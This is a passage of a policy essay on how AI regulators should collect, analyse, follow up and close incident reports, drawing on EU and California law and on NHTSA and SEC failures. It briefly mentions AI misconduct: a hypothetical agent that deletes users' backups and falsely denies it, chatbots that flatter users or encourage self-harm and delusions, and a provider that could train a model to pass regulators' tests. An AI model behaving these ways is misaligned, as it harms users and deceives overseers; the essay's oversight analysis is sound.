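| Inspect premises | Not mentioned in Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | No |

For models, *Article 91* lets the European Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider risks a fine if its response is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model if the provider's response doesn't establish whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

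The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests. A provider with those logs could read the test prompts and train the model to pass them. These arrangements took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

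The AI Act's 2026 amendments left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged but added Article 75a, on AI systems. In the text published by the Council of the EU, this article lets the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and require the company to retain data. If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

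Article 75a is especially useful for outside reports because the AI Office can use its powers under the article after a public complaint, even before opening an investigation. If the company behind Agent X also built the underlying model and sells the program in the EU, one complaint could lead to an order to keep the logs. The office would still have to connect the deletion to a duty under the Act, which may be difficult for an ordinary agent. The bioweapon prompt falls under the power to investigate systemic risks in models, but Articles 91 and 92 don't let the office order a company to preserve evidence, so officials should ask for the relevant records at once.

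The amended Act also promises the AI Office adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But this promise depends on the EU's budget process and sets no minimum number of staff.

California's emergency office can ask a developer for logs or a test version, but the developer can refuse. State law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, so a company that chooses to answer has some reason to be truthful. The law also requires large developers to keep information for five years, but only what they redact from their published safety documents, so it doesn't cover session logs or old models.

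California officials may be able to subpoena records under more general state laws. But an office that receives reports about dangerous models should not have to search for a legal basis while the developer's logs expire. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of reports to the office as unclear. With the power to preserve evidence and test models, the office could at least find out which reports are true.

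### When to act before confirmation

Sometimes the harm will be permanent before staff finish testing. If Agent X fails as often as the researcher found, and 1,000 people a month give it this task, as guessed earlier, about 70 more people would lose their backups during a two-week investigation. Whether to act sooner depends on how likely the report is to be true, how much harm early action would prevent, and how much harm it would do if the report were wrong.

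A warning takes users little time. Suppose the developer shows one to everyone who asks Agent X to free disk space with command approval turned off. Over two weeks, about 470 people would each spend five minutes on it, or roughly 40 hours in total. If the report were true and everyone heeded the warning, it would save 70 people two weeks of work each, or 5,600 hours. The warning would therefore be worth showing even if the report were only 1% likely to be true. However, people learn to ignore warnings that are often false.

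If a million people use Agent X and suspending it for everyone would lose each of them one hour of useful work, the total loss would be far greater than the 5,600 hours the suspension could save, even if the report is certainly true. Staff should therefore look for the narrowest measure that would prevent the permanent harm, and prefer one they can undo.

A low success rate is not very reassuring when people can exploit a flaw deliberately. If the bioweapon prompt works only 3% of the time, staff who try it 20 times will probably see nothing, but an attacker who tries it 99 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a qualified expert confirms that even one recorded answer would really help someone make a weapon, the body should ask the developer to block the prompt straight away and measure the success rate later.

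Under EU law, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the AI Act, but dangerous behaviour that breaks no rule would not be enough. The ordinary power to request measures against a systemic risk, in the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, is harder to use because officials must first test the model and find serious and substantiated concern.

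SB 53 has no equivalent, but it does require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Any early measure should have an end date and a test for lifting it. For the Agent X warning, the test could be 99 clean runs of the repaired version under the researcher's conditions. That result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%, or up to 37 lost backups a month. With 299 clean runs, the upper limit would fall to about 12 lost backups a month.

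## Finding patterns across many reports

Some reports remain weak evidence no matter how many questions staff ask. For example, the Agent X user's backups may have disappeared by coincidence while the agent was working. If 20 users report the same thing, coincidence becomes much less plausible, because each user would have needed a separate accident.

Suppose staff think there is a 5% chance that an agent deletes backups, and that a vague complaint is three times as likely to arrive if it does than if it doesn't. One complaint raises the chance to about 14%, and five raise it to about 93% if they are independent. If all five people wrote after reading the same angry post, their complaints are little more evidence than one would be.

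Staff also need a baseline to compare the total with. Among many millions of chatbot users, some will harm themselves whatever the chatbot does, so even a harmless product will accumulate complaints. The US reporting system for vaccines has the same problem, and its staff look for side effects that people report more often than expected from the normal background rate (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*).

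### The proportional reporting ratio

An oversight body may not know the background rate of self-harm among a chatbot's users, or even how many users it has. Medicines regulators often lack the equivalent figures for a drug, but one of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, requires only the reports. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm with the corresponding share for all other products.

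| | Reports of this harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The ratio is (a/(a+b)) ÷ (c/(c+d)).

Suppose an oversight body has 400 reports about one model, 40 of them about encouragement of self-harm. It has 3,000 reports about all other models, 60 of them about the same harm. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5. At a 2% share, only eight of the model's 400 reports would be about encouragement of self-harm.

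Regulators usually look further when there are at least three reports of the harm, the ratio is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the product made no difference. Here chi-squared is about 79 and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 3.4 to 7.4, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The more combinations staff check, the more high ratios they will find by chance. With 50 models and 40 kinds of harm, staff would calculate 2,000 ratios. Chi-squared would exceed 4 in about 90 of them by luck alone, about half with unusually many reports and the rest with unusually few. The other two conditions remove some of these false signals, but as in any screening, many of the remaining signals could be false if real problems are rare. When a ratio exceeds the threshold, staff should read the reports behind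 it, starting with the most serious harms.

An average over all users can also hide a danger to a few of them. Doctors first identified heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination as a general problem. Later analysis of the vaccine reports indicated that it mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group would have revealed this sooner. A form for AI reports could ask for the user's age range, because complaints from adults may hide a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

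### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 5 doesn't show that the model causes self-harm. If its users mostly reach it through a companion app that attracts lonely people, more of them may have been in crisis before they opened the app. To find out whether the model is the cause, staff have to read the conversations and test the model.

The ratio doesn't show how common the harm is either. Suppose the model has 40 million users and all the others together have 20 million. Then one user in a million has complained that this model encouraged self-harm, against three in a million for the others. This model has the lower rate of self-harm complaints, but its ratio is high because its users complain so little about anything else. They file 10 reports per million users in total, against 150 for its competitors.

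Oversight bodies should therefore ask a developer early on for the number of users, ideally broken down by age, country and type of use. The European Commission could probably demand these figures, but California's emergency office could only ask for them.

If every model shares a flaw, comparing models won't reveal it, because the ratio will be close to 1. Flattery might be such a flaw, since competing developers train their models in similar ways. Staff should therefore also track the overall share of reports about each harm over time.

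Harm that nobody reports doesn't enter the calculation. A job applicant whom an AI system rejected unfairly may not know that AI was involved. If a chatbot convinces someone of a delusion, that person may be delighted with the chatbot, and a relative is more likely to complain. Dai and colleagues suggest that reporting systems could accept reports from users' friends and families, which seems essential for such harms.

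### Under-reporting and surges

Under-reporting would leave the ratio unchanged if the same share of every type of harm went unreported for every product. In practice, a widely used office assistant might have a "report" button beside each answer, while a rival's customers have to search for a government website. Paying customers may also complain more than free users.

Staff can sometimes estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing channels. Suppose an oversight body's portal receives reports of 200 incidents in a year, developers report 150, and 30 are on both lists. The portal received 30 of the developers' 150, or 20%. If it also received 20% of all incidents, there were about 1,000 in total, and the two lists together contain 320 of them. This assumes the channels are independent. If both mostly pick up the worst cases, the true total is higher.

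Reporting can be very complete when many people have a duty or a habit of doing it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. A dead bird on a runway is much easier to notice than bad advice in a private conversation, so AI reporting is unlikely to come close to 91%.

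News coverage creates the opposite problem. Suppose a newspaper links a suicide to a rival chatbot, and 300 people then report the rival for encouraging self-harm. The other models now have 360 such reports out of 3,300, or 10.9%, and the first model's ratio falls from 5 to 0.9. This hides the signal even though the first model hasn't changed. A billing failure could hide it too. If 1,600 of the model's customers complained about being charged twice, its self-harm share would fall from 10% to 2% and its ratio to 1.

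Staff can guard against both by calculating the ratio each week, with and without billing complaints, and again without the product in the news. They should also record when each event happened and when the report arrived. A burst of reports about old events suggests publicity, whereas a burst about recent events could mean that an update has gone wrong.

Reports about Essure, a metal coil implanted as permanent birth control, show how hard surges are to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2002 and had received 943 reports of problems by late October 2013, about seven a month. Patients organised on Facebook and attracted press coverage. By the end of May 2015 the total was 5,093, an average of over 200 a month since late October 2013.

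The implant hadn't become 30 times as dangerous, so the early reports had greatly understated the problem, publicity had inflated the later ones, or, probably, both. The FDA required its strongest type of warning in 2016 and restricted sales in 2018. If staff had dismissed the surge as publicity, they would have ignored thousands of women who had only just learned that they could report problems.

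### The General Motors ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, received complaints about General Motors (GM) ignition switches for years but missed the defect. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, shutting down the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the US. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

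The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined what the regulator, NHTSA, had known. According to its report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and the recall. These covered every kind of fault, but some described the defect exactly.

In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. Contractors filed the report under headlight switches and other categories. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a copy of a letter in which she described the same problem to GM and called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

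GM's own submissions were just as scattered. The company filed one employee's account of a knee shutting off the engine under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the loose key under "Steering". A count by category would have split the reports into several small groups.

A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched the agency's website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off on the road. The trooper's report connected the switch to the air bags' failure to open. GM sent the report to the agency in 2007, and two employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the connection.

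That September, a member of the agency's staff proposed investigating air bags that hadn't opened in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel declined the proposal in November, after an air bag specialist argued against it because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The comparison misled the agency even though it could divide complaints by the number of vehicles produced, a kind of denominator that AI oversight bodies lack.

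One reason is that the specialist counted air bag complaints, while the stalling complaints that would have explained them were in other categories. A complaint rate also gives a death the same weight as a minor fault. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the data from manufacturers. Staff saw the danger in those rankings but not the cause, partly because they misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to open.

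### How the regulator read its complaints

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that a single employee read every incoming complaint. In 2014 about 330 arrived each working day, and the employee spent roughly half the day on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint. About 10% went to eight specialists for closer review, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the other 90% again.

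The first reader passed on a smaller share of the GM complaints than average. From 2013, when the agency began requiring specialists to note their reasons, until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and the first reader passed on 27 (3%). Eleven of the 27 were about front air bags that had failed to open, but specialists did not pursue them, giving reasons such as "minimal hazard".

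The first reader estimated that drivers named the wrong part in 50% to 75% of complaints and gave too little information to judge in about a quarter. Chatbot users will probably label problems no better, since one person may call "bad advice" what another calls "encouragement of self-harm". In the worked example, staff would therefore need to sort all 3,400 reports by what people wrote rather than by the box they ticked, and the group of 40 would be only as reliable as that sorting.

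The agency also missed evidence because its analysis program couldn't read the newer Word format that GM began using for most of its documents in 2012. The auditors found 13 GM reports about Cobalt air bags from 2012 and 2013 that might have concerned the switch. Staff had reviewed one of them before the recall, and they noticed only afterwards that the program had been skipping files.

The agency also ran statistical tests on data from manufacturers without working out what the results would look like if there were no defect, so it couldn't distinguish a dangerous trend from random variation. The proportional reporting ratio does have a built-in comparison, though the result depends heavily on which comparison is chosen.

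Officials preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to one. A rate that high suggests that they were waiting for nearly conclusive evidence before they investigated. In 2013 a specialist proposed looking into headlamp failures that had drawn about 400 complaints. Officials declined, partly because they doubted that an investigation would lead to a recall.

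The agency accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, but change was slow. In a follow-up on older recommendations, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but hadn't carried it out.

By 2019 a much larger share of complaints seems to have passed the first reading. The agency received 75,267 complaints that year, and 32,482 of them, or 43%, needed further review, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). The two audits may have counted slightly differently, but the gap between 10% and 43% is large.

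The bottleneck had moved to the investigations. The auditors sampled 35 of them and found that 33 had missed the agency's time targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days in the sample from 2018 and 2019. In September 2021, 74 of the 182 possible defects under review had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks.

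The agency's staff had grown from 54 to 88 in five years, but the number of new investigations hardly changed. The number of investigations understates the agency's effect, because manufacturers often recall cars before it opens a case. Still, an AI oversight body that hired more people to read reports but no one to investigate them could expect a similar queue.

### Complaints about Tesla's driving software

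In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes while using "Full Self-Driving." This software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. Of the 58 reports the investigation started with, 44 were complaints from owners, according to the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

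Several of the incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the problem was repeatable. No single complaint could have shown this. The agency understood that Tesla later took action at the intersection. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be several unconnected users quoting nearly the same prompt, which is another reason to keep the exact wording of every report.

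The count later rose to 80 incidents, 62 of them from owners' complaints, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. The agency still had to ask Tesla how many vehicles had the software and how far they had driven, as Ashraf reports in *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. Without the mileage, officials could tell that the software sometimes runs red lights, but not whether it does so more often than human drivers do.

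NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers a parallel investigation of crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. None of its nine incidents came from an owner's complaint. The agency opened the case because companies must report certain crashes that involve driving software. A driver can see the car go through a red light, but can't easily tell when a camera's view has degraded without triggering a warning.

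Company reports also had gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which officials believe could have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, officials moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a required step before they can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

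A few good reports can sometimes justify a review without a pattern across many. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the agency opened a formal review 16 days later (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the claim justifies a full investigation, but officials can check video of a car beside a speed limit sign without knowing how many other people have complained.

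Another Tesla petition shows that a large number of sincere reports does not prove a defect. It sought a recall of about 2.2 million cars over claims that they accelerated by themselves, and the agency rejected it in December 2026 (Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected*, 2026). Officials found no evidence that the alleged electronic fault had caused the incidents they reviewed (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026).

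*车主都说踩了刹车，数据里电门踩到95%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an examination of 336 complaints and the vehicle data from 61 crashes. In 38 of the crashes, the drivers insisted that they had braked, but the cars had recorded no braking, and most had recorded the accelerator pressed almost to the floor. The drivers' agreement was still evidence, and it may have been evidence about the pedals, because these cars slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and people who get used to that may leave a foot there in an emergency.

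An AI oversight body could misidentify the cause of complaints that an agent "ignored" its users. Staff might find in the logs that hundreds of people had clicked a confusing permission button. They should then correct their explanation but keep the case open, because the button still needs fixing.

Officials could test the drivers' accounts against the cars' records, but outsiders often can't. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal crash records with so many details blacked out.

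### What is known about chatbot complaints

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accepts complaints about almost any product. In 2025 the magazine WIRED used a public records request to obtain the 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that were filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about everyday annoyances, such as subscriptions that people couldn't cancel.

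A handful of the complaints, all from between March and August 2025, described delusions, paranoia or other mental health crises. OpenAI released its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April, and long articles about chatbots and delusions appeared in May and June. The update, the articles or both could explain the cluster, but at least one complaint came before either. In March, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a breakdown, not to take his medication.

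ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then, so fewer than one user in a million had complained to the FTC. The figure is almost useless for estimating how often the chatbot causes harm, because few people who have a disturbing conversation with it would think of writing to a consumer protection agency. The complaints are useful as leads, and a body with the power to obtain the conversations could have followed up every serious complaint within a few weeks.

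The AI Incident Database has more cases, but its editors and contributors add them largely from news reports. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters among these partly reflect what people chose to research.

Kosovo is the clearest example. After seeing reports of faked media around the country's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are among the 25 entries worldwide in the category of political influence. Because of Atherton's search, the proportional reporting ratio for Kosovo and political influence would be about 11, more than twice the ratio in the self-harm example.

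The dates can also mislead. The database added 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers in those three months, but at least eight of the events took place in 2024 or 2025. One entry in another category concerns a patient's stroke in May 2023, to which an AI-assisted surgical navigation system allegedly contributed. A chart of entries by the date they were added would show a rise in 2026 that reflects the editors' workload more than changes in AI.

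Eight of the 11 chatbot entries involve OpenAI's products. That might be because they behave worse, but ChatGPT also has an enormous number of users and attracts more reporters than its rivals.

The database can still show that a kind of harm has happened, and where. Staff who receive a strange report can search it for similar cases, and the Kosovo entries record cases that the international press had mostly ignored. But the database can't show that one developer's models are more dangerous than another's, or that harm doubled this year. Wei and Heim add that independent databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that neither industry nor government has fully supported them.

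### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues, of the University of California, propose a system designed from the start to find patterns, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, the organisation running the scheme continuously combines the reports, and certain results lead to action. When the researchers wrote, they knew of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

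Most complaint systems lack the last part. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, patterns in the complaints have never led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data. This may be too harsh, since the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. But a customer who gets a refund can't tell whether anyone counted how many other people had the same problem.

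When an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people, users posted absurd examples on X, and likes and reposts pushed them to the top of users' feeds. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives whom long conversations with ChatGPT had drawn into "spiritual delusions". Those reports got no comparably decisive response.

The second problem was harder to fix, because OpenAI couldn't simply restore an older version. Dai and colleagues suspect that the way people reported it also mattered. Posts on X made the flattery look like one problem that affected everybody, while posts on Reddit described a series of individual tragedies. A public body shouldn't have to depend on which failures are easier to joke about.

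Under their proposal, the people running the scheme decide what would trigger action and how to test for it. Testing is difficult because reports arrive every day. If staff rerun an ordinary statistical test each morning and act the first time the result looks significant, they will eventually act on a fluke. In earlier work on discrimination in lending, Dai and colleagues used a sequential test, which limits the risk of a false alarm however often staff check the results.

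A simple version for the self-harm example starts with a score of 1. Staff expect 2% of reports about a normal model to concern self-harm and want to detect a share of 10%. Each self-harm report multiplies the score by 5 (10% ÷ 2%), and every other report multiplies it by about 0.92 (90% ÷ 98%). If the true share is 2%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If four of the first 40 reports are about self-harm, the score is about 29, and staff would start an investigation. If only three are, the score is about 5, and staff would wait. For a model whose true share of self-harm reports is 10%, the score would typically cross the threshold after around 40 reports, long before the body had collected 400. Investigating early matters because each further self-harm report may be about another person in danger.

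The guarantee assumes that reports are independent and that the 2% baseline is stable. A single news story can break both assumptions. The lending method allows for some variation by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, but nobody yet knows what a realistic limit would be for chatbots. Organised campaigns are also a risk, as when angry customers flood a product with bad reviews. Staff should read the reports behind an alarm before they act on it publicly.

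Who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results. A hospital that collects doctors' corrections to an AI note-taker can warn its own staff and press the supplier for a fix. An outside group can only apply pressure, and may run out of money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered reports from YouTube users and found that the site's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

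A public authority with stable funding and the power to demand usage figures would avoid several of these weaknesses. It would still need a named person to respond when the score crosses the threshold. After declining to investigate the GM air bags in 2007, the car regulator assigned an employee to watch for further failures. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the employee left in 2008 and nobody took over.

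## Assigning reports, following them up and closing them

The car regulator stopped watching GM's air bags when one employee left, because the task was assigned to that employee rather than to a position. The SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff is more worrying. Officials with the power to investigate received correct, detailed tips and investigated more than once, but still missed the fraud.

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to earn steady profits for them by trading shares and options. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, spent eight months finding out why the agency hadn't stopped him. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people.

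### The warnings about Madoff

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff from very different sources between June 1992 and his confession, according to Kotz's testimony to a Senate committee (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). A hedge fund manager wrote in 2003 that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails at another firm that explained, step by step, why Madoff couldn't be trading the options he claimed to trade. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote in October 2005. A "concerned citizen" sent a letter in December 2006 and sent it again in March 2008, adding that Madoff kept two sets of records.

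The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston who had no connection to Madoff's firm. He sent versions of it in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. In the last, he listed about 30 warning signs, including the unrealistic volume of options Madoff claimed to trade, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

According to the inspector general's full report, the SEC's Boston office did nothing with the first version. It passed the second to the New York office, which took one day to decide against an investigation. In 2005 Boston staff found the complaint credible and made sure New York received it. New York gave most of the work to a lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation. So the case went to people who didn't understand the complaint, and the Boston staff who did had no further say in it.

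### Five checks that staff didn't finish

A Ponzi scheme of this kind is easy to expose because a third party can confirm that the trades don't exist. Over three rounds of inquiry, SEC staff five times came close to making such a check.

| Inquiry | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Trading records from the central securities depository | Staff got the records from Madoff instead |
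| First examination, 2004–05 | A letter asking the brokers' regulator for trading data | Staff drafted it but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination, 2004–05 | A question to the institution that Madoff said processed his trades | It reported no activity; a manager didn't follow up, and the examiners say they never saw the answer |
| Investigation after the 2005 complaint | A question to the brokers' regulator about options held on one date | It reported none, and staff took no further steps |
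| The same investigation | A letter to the European firms supposedly on the other side of the trades | Staff drafted it but decided not to send it |

In both examinations, inexperienced teams looked mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. The teams worked in different offices, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them that the other already had the information it was requesting. The later investigation dealt mostly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He registered in 2006, but the SEC didn't examine him after that.

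Kotz found that many private firms saw the same warning signs at the time and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise, even though they had no power to demand records. Their decision was easier because they could decline to invest on suspicion alone, while the SEC needed proof, but the SEC could have got that proof by sending a letter. Kotz also found no evidence of bribery or of interference by senior officials, so the mistakes seem to have come from ordinary casework habits, which any agency can have.

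The failed inquiries also did harm of their own, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and this reassured some of them. An AI developer could use a closed case in the same way. A closing note should therefore state which allegation staff tested and how, so that nobody can present a check of one allegation as proof that the developer did nothing wrong.

### What the SEC changed

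Kotz's draft recommendations addressed most of these errors. Under them, staff would record why they did or didn't act on each tip, and who decided. They would meet time limits, interview the source of any credible complaint in depth and verify a sample of trades with third parties. Someone experienced in the subject would review a tip before the agency dropped it, and staff would assess new complaints even while a case was waiting to close.

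Another SEC case had already shown that written procedures were not enough by themselves. A man named McLaughlin sent the agency at least 16 complaints connected with the company Metromedia. Two of them sat for two years in an accounting group that was supposed to review them quickly, and the SEC Office of Inspector General (2010) concluded that the group's failure to follow its written procedures may have contributed to the delay. A form letter misled McLaughlin about what the agency was doing with another complaint. An assistant director claimed not to have received the complaints. The Inspector General found that staff began examining them only after McLaughlin contacted Congress and the SEC chairman's office, when it was too late to stop the sale of Metromedia's assets.

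The SEC has since put tips, complaints and referrals into one database and made one group, the Office of Market Intelligence, responsible for sorting them all. The SEC describes its reviewers as lawyers, accountants, market surveillance specialists and support staff. According to the National Law Review, at least two lawyers evaluate each tip, and tips that are specific, credible and timely go to a regional office, a specialist unit or an enforcement group.

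This design stops two teams from unknowingly examining the same firm, provided that every tip gets into the database, but some tips didn't. The SEC's intake policy required its ombudsman, who helps the public deal with the agency, to log tips. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022), the ombudsman instead told about 300 investors to file their claims themselves. When auditors asked about this in 2021, the ombudsman produced a spreadsheet that falsely credited the office with tips other people had entered. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Findings Related to the Former SEC Ombudsman* (2022) records that the investigation followed anonymous allegations.

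Presumably some of those 300 investors did file and others gave up. An AI oversight body will have similar informal routes, such as a press office or a scientist whom researchers already know. Somebody should check the emails and calls that arrive there against the database once a quarter.

The audit that found the missing entries, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021), made five recommendations for improving the system rather than replacing it. It is much harder to establish whether the system would catch another Madoff. Frauds of that size are so rare that a decade without one proves little, and an audit of procedures can't show how many tips staff wrongly dropped unless the auditors reinvestigate some of the dropped tips.

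### A named owner and a deadline for each stage

Each case should have one named owner from the first reading until it closes, and a deputy who takes over automatically if the owner leaves. The risk in transferring a case is that the sender forwards the file and forgets it, the recipient later denies having received it, and nobody is responsible. The database should therefore keep the case assigned to the sender until the recipient accepts it.

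Before closing a referred case, the office handling it should also tell whoever referred it and give them a few days to object. In the Madoff case, that rule would have given the Boston staff a chance to tell the New York office that it had investigated the wrong question.

No study has established the best deadlines for AI reports. The following deadlines would suit a body that receives 10,000 reports a month and can investigate about 100.

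| Stage | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Automatic | Immediate |
| First reading | Duty reader | One working day |
| Request to the developer to keep its records | Duty reader | The same day as the first reading |
| Decision to investigate, wait or close | Case owner | Ten working days |
| First test of the reported behaviour, if staff investigate | Case owner and a specialist | 30 days after the decision |
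| Reply to the reporter with reasons | Case owner | Three months after the report arrived |
| Review of a case that is waiting | The owner's manager | Every three months |

Two or three people could do the first reading. About 480 reports would arrive each working day, and at two minutes each they would take 16 hours to read. Emergencies would still go straight to the duty officer at any hour.

The fourth deadline is for deciding what to do with a report, not for finishing the investigation. Staff have time for only 100 cases a month, so they will have to leave some credible reports waiting. They should be able to record "wait" as their decision, with a date for looking again, because otherwise the easiest way to meet the deadline is to close the case.

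Bodies can also miss their deadlines, as the car regulator did with its time targets. An overdue case should move automatically to the owner's manager, and the body should publish the share of cases overdue at each stage. Publishing these figures will show the legislature where cases are held up, although neither step will add investigators.

Kotz wanted an experienced reviewer for every tip the SEC was about to drop. An AI oversight body probably wouldn't have enough reviewers for that, since it would drop more than 9,000 reports a month. A workable compromise is to require a specialist's agreement to drop a report only when the harm would be serious if the report were true, and to rely on random audits for the rest. The specialist has to know the report's subject. Two lawyers are unlikely to notice that a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work, just as the SEC's lawyers didn't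 appreciate Markopolos's point about options.

Staff also need to be free to change the question they are investigating. SEC examiners seem to have looked for front-running partly because they knew how to, and one of Kotz's draft recommendations was that the skills of the available team shouldn't determine the scope of an examination. If a data protection specialist takes on the Agent X case, the investigation could easily shift to whether the agent was allowed to read the files, and nobody would examine the false denial.

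### Closing a case and reopening it

The owner should choose a reason for closing from a short list: outside the body's powers, duplicate, nothing checkable, not reproduced, harm too small, or fixed and retested. The file should also name the person who decided and state what staff did not test. Staff should use "no fault found" only when they have tested the allegation itself using evidence the developer doesn't control.

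Closed cases have to stay searchable, because several reports that are each too weak to pursue can together be strong evidence. In the earlier example, a single complaint about deleted backups left the chance of a real fault at about 14%. If staff investigate only above 50%, they will reasonably close that case. A second independent complaint raises the chance to 32%, and a third to 59%. But if five officials each receive one complaint and judge it alone, all five will close their cases.

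The oversight body should check each new report against closed cases by system, version and behaviour, and send it to the owner of any case that matches. The owner can then spend an hour deciding whether the new report is independent of the earlier one and whether it changes the result. If the flaw could kill many people, a second report should be enough to reopen the case, because the body shouldn't wait until the flaw is as likely as not to be real.

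Another reason to keep the link is that a problem may return after it has been fixed. Suppose staff close the Agent X case after 299 clean runs of a repaired version, and two months later somebody reports that the next version has deleted a folder of photographs. Staff could have an answer within a day or two, because the old file contains the test, the controls and a contact at the developer.

### The EU's deadlines for answering whistleblowers

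The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter asks them not to or acknowledging it could expose the reporter's identity. Within three months, or six in justified cases, they must tell the reporter what action they have taken or plan to take, and why. They may close minor or repetitive reports, but they must notify the reporter and give reasons. When they receive many reports, they may deal with the serious ones first.

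The Directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, so it usually leaves out chatbot users and unpaid researchers. They can use the EU's public complaint tool, but it has no deadline for a reply.

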